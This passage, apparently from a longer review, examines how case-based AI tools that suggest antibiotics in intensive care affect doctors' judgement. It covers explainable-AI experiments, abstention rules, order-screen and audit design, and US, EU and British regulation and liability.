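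| Similar patients, all of whom survived | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 96% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each patient were independent evidence. Five patients from the same outbreak, treated by the same consultant, provide less information than five unrelated patients.

Comparisons between drugs are weaker still. A doctor might see that all five similar patients on a broad drug survived, but only three of five on a narrow one did. This is weak evidence for the broad drug, because if the drugs are equally good and two of the ten patients die, both deaths will fall in the same group about 44% of the time.

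The way software selects cases can also make the evidence misleading. The Portuguese system searched only successful treatments, so a doctor would always see five successes out of five. Displaying the total numbers of similar patients and treatment failures beside the individual cases would reduce this risk.

### Where intensive care doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 intensive care doctors looked in a simulated unit as they again received safe and unsafe AI advice on fluid and vasopressor doses. Four explanations appeared together beside each recommendation.

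One explanation showed training examples, the past data from which an AI system learns. This was the closest of the four to a case-based display. The researchers compared how much doctors looked at each explanation with how much they would have done by chance, given the share of their view it took up:

| Explanation | Gaze as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 6.1 |
| Predicted mortality | 5.3 |
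| Difference in the estimated value of treatments | 4.2 |
| Most important patient facts | 3.3 |

Doctors looked at the training examples most, relative to their size, but rated them only 1.4 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations overall. They may have found the examples interesting but unhelpful, or looked longer because the examples were hard to read. Doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the patient, chart and monitor. People tend to blink more when they are concentrating less, so doctors may have looked at the output for a long time without studying it carefully.

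Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe (an average of 962 times) than when it was safe (704). For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, and Nagendran and colleagues found no clear difference. They conclude that the explanations did not appear to help doctors reject unsafe advice.

That conclusion is tentative because the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference reliably. The rise from 75 to 94 is about 25%. Doctors also saw all four explanations on the screen together, so the experiment cannot show how they would have used training examples alone.

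### Similar images in dermatology

Two much larger experiments tested similar cases shown as images. Xu, Hu and colleagues report them in a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which covers 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final article under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The following figures come from the preprint.

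Each member of the public judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The software was wrong about two of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to see its prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, three similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that was already old by the time of publication. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output:

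| Display | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, similar images added 2.3 points when the software was right and subtracted 2.4 points when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the software slightly more in both cases, rather than helping them tell good advice from bad, although these differences could be due to chance. Similar images still gave a larger overall gain than the prediction alone (6.3 points against 4.8) because the software was right about ten of the 12 images. The advantage would disappear if the software were right only half the time.

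The choice of images probably limited their value. All three had the diagnosis the software predicted, so a harmless mole that the software had mistaken for melanoma appeared beside three images labelled melanoma. An antibiotic tool would do something similar if it suggested meropenem and then showed only patients who had received it.

The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. Similar images raised this by 21.0 percentage points and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8, but again the difference was not statistically significant. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction.

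When the software was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and they found that medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task. But the result is weaker evidence of resistance to bad advice than it appears, because the physicians' accuracy was already low, and a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the software's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before.

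Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. But 20 of them did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some made a diagnosis before seeing it. Others saw it from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered with the output hidden. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for either the public or physicians.

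Seeing the advice first seemed to increase deference. The researchers called people deferential if they were correct only on images that the software had also judged correctly. Among the public, the share of deferential people rose by an average of 8.4 points when the advice came first, though this was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, when the advice came with written explanations.

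This experiment gives only modest support to the sensible idea that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "clear evidence", partly because their measure can label independent doctors as deferential. A physician who ignored the software and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both images that the software got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential.

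### What 100 similar patients changed

The think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues is closer to case-based advice in intensive care, although its displays summarised the 100 most similar past patients instead of showing individual records. Each doctor reviewed four sepsis patients, three with a different AI display each and one without AI.

Mentioning a treatment could lead a doctor to consider it. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The mention may have helped, since the man probably had too much fluid, but a display could lead doctors to consider a harmful treatment in the same way.

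Doctors also rejected results that came from similar patients. For two patients, the displays linked the best outcomes to giving neither fluid nor vasopressors, and many doctors disagreed. One explained that a patient's kidneys were probably failing because of liver disease, so the patient needed a higher blood pressure. The past patients who received neither treatment may have been less ill, which could explain their better outcomes (confounding by indication).

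These doctors relied on their knowledge of how the body works rather than on inspecting the past patients. Some doctors also thought of new reasons to accept a recommendation that initially surprised them.

In difficult cases, the doctors most wanted concrete statistics about relevant patients, which one called "true data". But the interactive displays showed no result when fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received the chosen treatment, and some doctors found this frustrating. The rule reasonably guards against conclusions drawn from very few patients, but it leaves doctors without this help when they are considering the most unusual treatments.

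### Which cases to show

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether examples work better than a list of important features. Sivaraman and colleagues compare a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which examples led to better decisions on general-knowledge tasks, with a chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, in which features did better. Chen's participants saw several examples and learned whether the AI had been right about each one, while Prinster's saw a single similar image. These differences may explain the results better than any general advantage of examples or features.

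An antibiotic tool could copy the more informative design by showing, for each similar patient, what it would have suggested before the culture result and whether that drug was active against the organism that later grew. If the suggested drug would have been inactive against the organism in two of the five closest patients, the doctor would have a reason to question the tool's suggestion for the new patient, even if that patient matched all five perfectly. For this check, the tool would have to leave each past patient's own record out of the search, because otherwise it could retrieve the treatment that patient had received.

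## What has to be in place for the clinician to keep the final say?

A display that shows a poor match protects the patient only if the doctor can act on it. With the tools described so far, the doctor formally makes the decision, because no antibiotic reaches the patient until a doctor prescribes it. It is harder to ensure that doctors can disagree in practice. A doctor who doubts a suggestion must be able to check it, choose another drug and get that drug to the patient, without much more effort or personal risk than accepting the suggestion would involve. This requires time, relevant information, competence, an easy way to refuse and no penalty for refusing.

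### A junior doctor at three in the morning

Suppose a junior doctor is alone on an intensive care unit at night when a 70-year-old woman goes into septic shock, probably from a urinary infection. The case-based tool suggests piperacillin-tazobactam, which most of the closest-matching past patients received. Six weeks ago, her urine sample at another hospital grew bacteria resistant to that drug.

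The patient should ideally receive the first antibiotic dose within an hour. In that hour the doctor also has to examine the patient, take cultures, give fluid and probably start a vasopressor. If that leaves five minutes to choose the antibiotic, the doctor can read a drug name and one reason for it, but can't compare three past patients with the current one.

The most important fact is in another hospital's records. The doctor might still find it by telephoning or asking the family, but only if something prompts the question, and the system's suggestion may not. Festor and colleagues found that doctors in a simulated intensive care unit looked no more at the patient's monitor and chart after unsafe advice than after safe advice, although they looked more at the AI screen. A line on that screen reading "no earlier cultures found" would therefore probably help more than a reminder to check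 the notes.

Competence here means knowing that a previous culture growing resistant bacteria should outweigh a close match on lactate and blood pressure, and that the tool did not have that culture result. A consultant would probably know both. Juniors in the simulation made up for their inexperience by asking for help more often, which is harder to do when the person they would ask is asleep.

How easily a doctor can refuse a recommendation depends on the design of the order screen. If accepting takes one tap but refusing takes a drug search, a typed reason and a second confirmation, a tired doctor with a mild doubt will often accept.

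The penalty for refusing the system's advice may be only an awkward phone call. It may also be extra paperwork, which the doctors who tried KINBIOTICS expected, or the fear of having to explain the refusal after a patient dies.

This doctor has full formal authority but, in practice, very little ability to disagree. An on-screen notice that the clinician makes the final decision would not help. Most of what would help has to be in place before the shift starts.

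### Recording the doctor's own choice first

The tool can prompt the doctor to enter a drug before it shows its own suggestion. Festor and colleagues did this in their simulation, and also asked doctors beforehand how confident they were and whether they wanted help from a senior colleague.

There is only modest evidence that recording a doctor's own choice before showing the tool's advice protects the doctor from being led by it. In the dermatology experiments, the order of advice and diagnosis made no difference to final accuracy. The first choice is more valuable as a record, because without it nobody can later tell whether a doctor agreed with the tool or gave in to it.

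Entering a drug takes a few seconds, but doctors may type the unit's usual drug just to get past the screen, which would make the record worthless. In septic shock, the entry should take a single tap, and the unit should let the doctor skip it.

### When the tool should withhold a suggestion

A minimum similarity score keeps the tool from suggesting a drug when no stored patient is similar enough to the current one. The most detailed rules for withholding antibiotic advice come from rule-based rather than case-based software. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) describe a design for empirical prescribing in which the software can only recommend a class of antibiotic or explicitly decline to recommend one. They call declining "abstention" and count it as correct whenever the rules require it.

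The design separates the clinical rules, which pick out possible antibiotics, from the governance rules, which determine whether the software may recommend any of them. In a fixed order, the software checks that the required facts are present and consistent, applies the clinical rules, then tests each candidate against exclusions and stewardship limits and rejects any that fail. It must prefer a narrow class where the clinical rules allow one, and can recommend a broader one only with an explicit justification.

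Each abstention carries one of five reasons, most of which translate readily to case retrieval:

| Reason for abstaining | A case-based equivalent |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Allergy status or suspected source is blank |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | No stored patient reaches the minimum similarity |
| Conflicting signals | The closest patients received drugs with very different spectra, and nothing recorded explains why |
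| Explicit exclusion | The patient belongs to a group the tool is not meant for |
| Conservative ambiguity | Doubt remains although every other check has passed |

The exclusions may be the most useful. A single rule excluding patients with neutropenic sepsis would have prevented four of the early Imperial tool's seven failures in empirical therapy on general wards, though it would also have blocked one good suggestion. The last reason in the table is too vague to copy unless the designers attach a number to it. Without one, it could be used to label any abstention that nobody can explain.

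Other parts of the framework do not fit a case-based tool. Gárate and colleagues rule out ranking, scores and learning from data, but a case-based tool ranks patients by score and changes as its case base grows. They also want identical inputs to give identical outputs. That is possible only with a fixed, numbered version of the case base, so the hospital would have to record which version produced each suggestion.

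Gárate and colleagues propose testing with a fixed set of invented patients, each built to trigger one rule, with the expected response written down in advance. A hospital could adapt this method slightly for a case-based tool by rerunning the set every time it adds cases and investigating any answer that changes. Passing would show that the rules work as written, but not that patients do better, and the researchers do not claim that it would. A tool could also pass every test and still abstain for most real patients, because the invented ones are not meant to be typical.

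When the tool abstains, it withholds good suggestions as well as bad ones. Developers can weigh the two by replaying old cases with different similarity minimums. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, a minimum of 0.70 produces 900 suggestions, of which 90 fail to cover the organism. A minimum of 0.85 produces 600, of which 36 fail. The stricter minimum therefore withholds 54 bad suggestions and 246 good ones.

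Abstaining may do little for safety, because doctors deciding alone also miss organisms. In the main Imperial evaluation, doctors' prescriptions missed the organism in 17% of patients. At that rate, they would miss it in 51 of the 300 patients for whom the tool now abstains, compared with 54 for the tool. Patients without a close match are also likely to be the ones doctors find hardest. Developers should therefore set the minimum by comparing the tool with doctors in the same patients, not by the tool's error rate alone.

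When the tool abstains in a case of septic shock, the doctor still has to treat the patient. The framework rightly forbids fallback suggestions, because a default drug would look like advice about this patient. But the screen can show why the tool abstained and link to the unit's guideline and the on-call infection specialist.

### Showing the failures

When the tool suggests a drug, it should show the most similar past patient in whom that drug failed and the total number of failures. None of the experiments described so far tested this with antibiotics, so we can only guess how it would affect prescribing.

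Showing failures gives the doctor more to read, and it can mislead because a death on a narrow drug is an obvious failure, while a broad drug's failures, such as a *C. difficile* infection three weeks later, may never be recorded in the case. A display that counts only deaths and organisms the antibiotic didn't cover would push doctors towards broad drugs such as meropenem, so the case base needs a field for later harm from the antibiotic.

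### Leaving the order blank

If the tool places its suggested drug in the order, ready to sign, the doctor has to object to that drug rather than choose one. A safer design opens the order with no drug selected and lists the suggestion beside the alternatives. Once the doctor has chosen, the software can fill in the dose and route, which saves time and avoids typing errors.

Steering doctors as they order can be welcome when the advice is right in nearly every case where it appears, as with the ordering prompts for low-risk patients outside intensive care. In intensive care, starting from a blank order means doctors make a few extra taps and perhaps miss some good prompts towards narrower-spectrum antibiotics.

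Whether doctors should have to give a reason for refusing the tool's advice is a harder question. Bosetti and colleagues cite a review of 162 randomised trials of decision support, in which systems that improved the main outcome or at least half of the others were more likely to require a reason. Having to give one probably makes doctors follow good advice more often, but it should also make them follow bad advice more often, and it makes refusing harder than accepting. A compromise is to show a short list of reasons, such as "earlier resistant culture" or "allergy", after the drug is on its way, and let the doctor choose one with a single tap. The same list should appear when a doctor abandons their own first choice for the tool's, so that both decisions take the same effort.

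### Calling someone more senior

In a single-centre trial of rapid testing, a microbiologist's advice helped doctors act on far more of the results. Decision-support software could also bring in expert advice by alerting a consultant or infection specialist whenever the doctor's choice differs from its recommendation.

The doctor should have to make the call whenever their first choice differs from the tool's, whichever drug they end up prescribing. If only a refusal triggers the call, a junior doctor who would rather not wake anyone can avoid it by accepting the tool's suggestion. The need to compare the two choices is another reason to record the doctor's first one.

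The call must not delay treatment. A unit could agree in advance that when a patient is in shock, the doctor gives whichever of the two drugs covers more of the likely organisms and then calls the specialist. Some patients would get a broader drug than they needed for the first dose, but the specialist could correct that before the next dose.

Routing also takes up senior doctors' time. In the simulation, doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any AI advice. Bosetti and colleagues note that stewardship programmes are typically confined to regular working hours, so a hospital that promises specialist advice at night would have to pay for it. It could limit night calls to cases where the patient is in shock or the disagreement would change which organisms the treatment covers, and leave the rest for the morning round.

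### Reviewing the drug when the cultures return

Doctors can correct a poor first choice at a later review, but in the COMPASS trial they often skipped this optional step. Bosetti and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance force and persuasion, because doctors ignore optional features and resist overly strict ones. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to frequent or repeated alerts.

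Sending one alert per patient, when the laboratory reports an organism, would be consistent with both warnings. The alert should go to a named doctor on the day shift and list the narrowest-spectrum drugs active against the organism. Since cultures often fail to identify an organism, the tool also needs a fixed deadline, perhaps 72 hours, at which someone decides whether to stop the antibiotics. The stored case should then record the outcome and whether the tool influenced the prescription, so that the tool's advice is not later counted as independent evidence.

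### What a low override rate can hide

Hospitals that use decision support can easily measure its override rate, the share of suggestions that doctors reject. But they can't tell from a low rate alone whether the advice is good or doctors have stopped checking it.

In an invented example, two units each receive 200 suggestions. Later cultures show that 180 suggestions in each unit covered the organism and 20 did not. This 10% error rate is close to the one in the main Imperial evaluation.

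| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected suggestions that missed the organism | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Rejected suggestions that covered it | 6 of 180 (3%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Override rate | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Doctors in Unit A mostly reject the bad suggestions, while doctors in Unit B reject good and bad suggestions equally often. If both units have the same override rate, a manager who saw only that rate would think they were equally careful.

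An audit that separates the two needs the doctor's first choice, the tool's suggestion, the final prescription and a judgement of both drugs. Cultures alone are not enough to judge the drugs, because they are often negative, cannot show that a drug was unnecessary, and may reveal resistance that no one could have foreseen. Infection specialists should therefore grade both drugs in a sample of disagreements, using only what was known at the time and without being told which drug the tool suggested.

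The audit would then count how often doctors switched to the tool's drug when it was better than their own choice, and how often they switched when it was worse. Doctors who weigh the advice should switch far more often when the tool's drug is better, while doctors who accept it passively should switch about equally often in both cases. Breaking the results down by time of day, seniority and whether the tool suggested a broader or narrower antibiotic would show whether junior doctors defer more at night, or whether all doctors accept only the broader suggestions.

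Such an audit is slow because bad suggestions are fairly rare. Unit A's 14 rejections out of 20 are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A hospital can get a quicker answer by giving its doctors simulated patients with deliberately wrong suggestions, though this is less realistic. It still needs the live audit as well. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened outcomes once a hospital used it.

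### American law and the time to review

In the United States, the practical ability to disagree partly determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool at all. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions:

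1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

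The guidance is not binding, but it shows what a developer should expect. The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. For this reason, a tool that chooses the first antibiotic in septic shock would very probably count as a device, however well it displayed its cases. Under the guidance, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm also counts as a device.

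The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency left open when a decision counts as "time-critical". In a town hall on 11 March, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care or with intensive care patients does not by itself make software a device. The test is whether the user has time to consider the basis for its recommendation. The same search for similar patients could therefore be a device function in the first hour and exempt on day three, when the doctor is deciding whether to narrow the treatment.

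The other conditions would also constrain a case-based tool. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this software as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. In intensive care, several drugs are often defensible, so a list of options would be legally safer than the single recommendation many doctors want. A tool that matched patients on the course of their vital signs would fail the first condition, because the FDA treats isolated vital signs as medical information but hourly heart rates and oxygen levels as a pattern.

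The FDA's guidance describes two tools that come close to case retrieval, both of which rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool is exempt from regulation as a device because it provides the full studies, identifies those that best match the patient and explains the ranking. The depression tool is a device because it omits the full reports and doesn't identify the best matches. By analogy, a case-based tool should let doctors open the closest cases. But those cases are patient records rather than studies, and the FDA expects information other than the patient's own to be independently verified. The guidance has no example of software that retrieves individual patients' treatments, so it is unclear whether a hospital's unreviewed prescriptions would qualify.

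An exempt tool can still give bad advice. The official at the town hall also said the FDA doesn't recommend any specific usability testing to prove that doctors can independently review the basis for a tool's advice. A developer could formally meet the fourth condition with explanations that hardly anyone opens.

### European and British law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring that clinicians have the final say in practice. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Leaving a junior clinician alone at night with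 no one to call would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

Neither duty yet applies to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices, until 2 August 2028. AI systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a case base that grows every week changes a tool's design. A milder duty on AI literacy, softened by the same regulation, already applies and requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

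The EU's rules for high-risk AI probably cover case-based tools, even those without a neural network. The regulation's list of AI types, used to authorise the bodies that assess high-risk systems, includes knowledge-based and search-based systems. EU device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions, and an AI device that needs this assessment is classed as high-risk.

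In December 2025, the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Parliament and Council declined to do so in May 2026. The position could change again because a separate revision of the device rules is still pending. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal for that revision would make device law the primary framework. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December.

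In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software with a medical purpose. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The 2002 regulations have no counterpart to Article 14, and many decision support programs have fallen into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. NHS clinical safety standards have for years called for both the manufacturer and the hospital to identify hazards and record how they control them. A hospital could use that process to require the safeguards described here, though the 2002 regulations do not require them.

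### Who answers for harm

Suppose the doctor follows the tool and gives the woman piperacillin-tazobactam, and she dies of the resistant infection. In England, her family would normally claim against the NHS trust, which is responsible for its employees' negligence. The court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the choice, and whether that support has a logical basis. Following the software would not be a defence in itself. If the earlier culture was easy to find, a doctor who never looked for it could be negligent, whatever the tool suggested.

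The same test applies if a doctor rejects good advice. Departing from a suggestion is not negligent in itself, and a brief reason written at the time would help the doctor's defence. The law is unsettled on how much the suggestion counts as evidence of proper care. If most doctors come to use such tools, claimants could argue that a responsible doctor would have followed the advice, or at least consulted it. That would put doctors under legal pressure to follow the tool, even though they would formally keep the final say.

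The trust may also be directly at fault, for example if it introduced the tool without training or left a junior without senior cover. The developer could be liable for a defective product, but Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates this kind of software, and it is uncertain whether a program supplied without a physical object counts as a product. By contrast, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, malpractice is mainly a matter of state law, and courts have been inconsistent about whether software is a product. The FDA exemption doesn't determine who is liable for an injury.

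Case-based tools make it harder to divide blame for a wrong suggestion, because the developer supplies the search and the hospital supplies the cases. The fault looks like the developer's if the search formula gave lactate too much weight, and like the hospital's if a clerk had recorded a failed treatment as a success. Often both will have contributed. A contract between them can divide the cost, but it cannot remove the patient's right to claim.

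The safeguards also create evidence that could be used in a lawsuit. If a doctor first enters meropenem, switches to the tool's narrower suggestion and the patient dies, the record will show that the doctor first chose a drug that might have worked. Doctors who expect lawyers to read that entry may stop switching to narrower drugs, or may enter whatever they think the tool will suggest. To get honest first choices, a hospital should tell its staff beforehand who can see them. It should also promise not to discipline anyone merely for disagreeing with the software or changing their mind, though it cannot promise that a court will never ask for the record.
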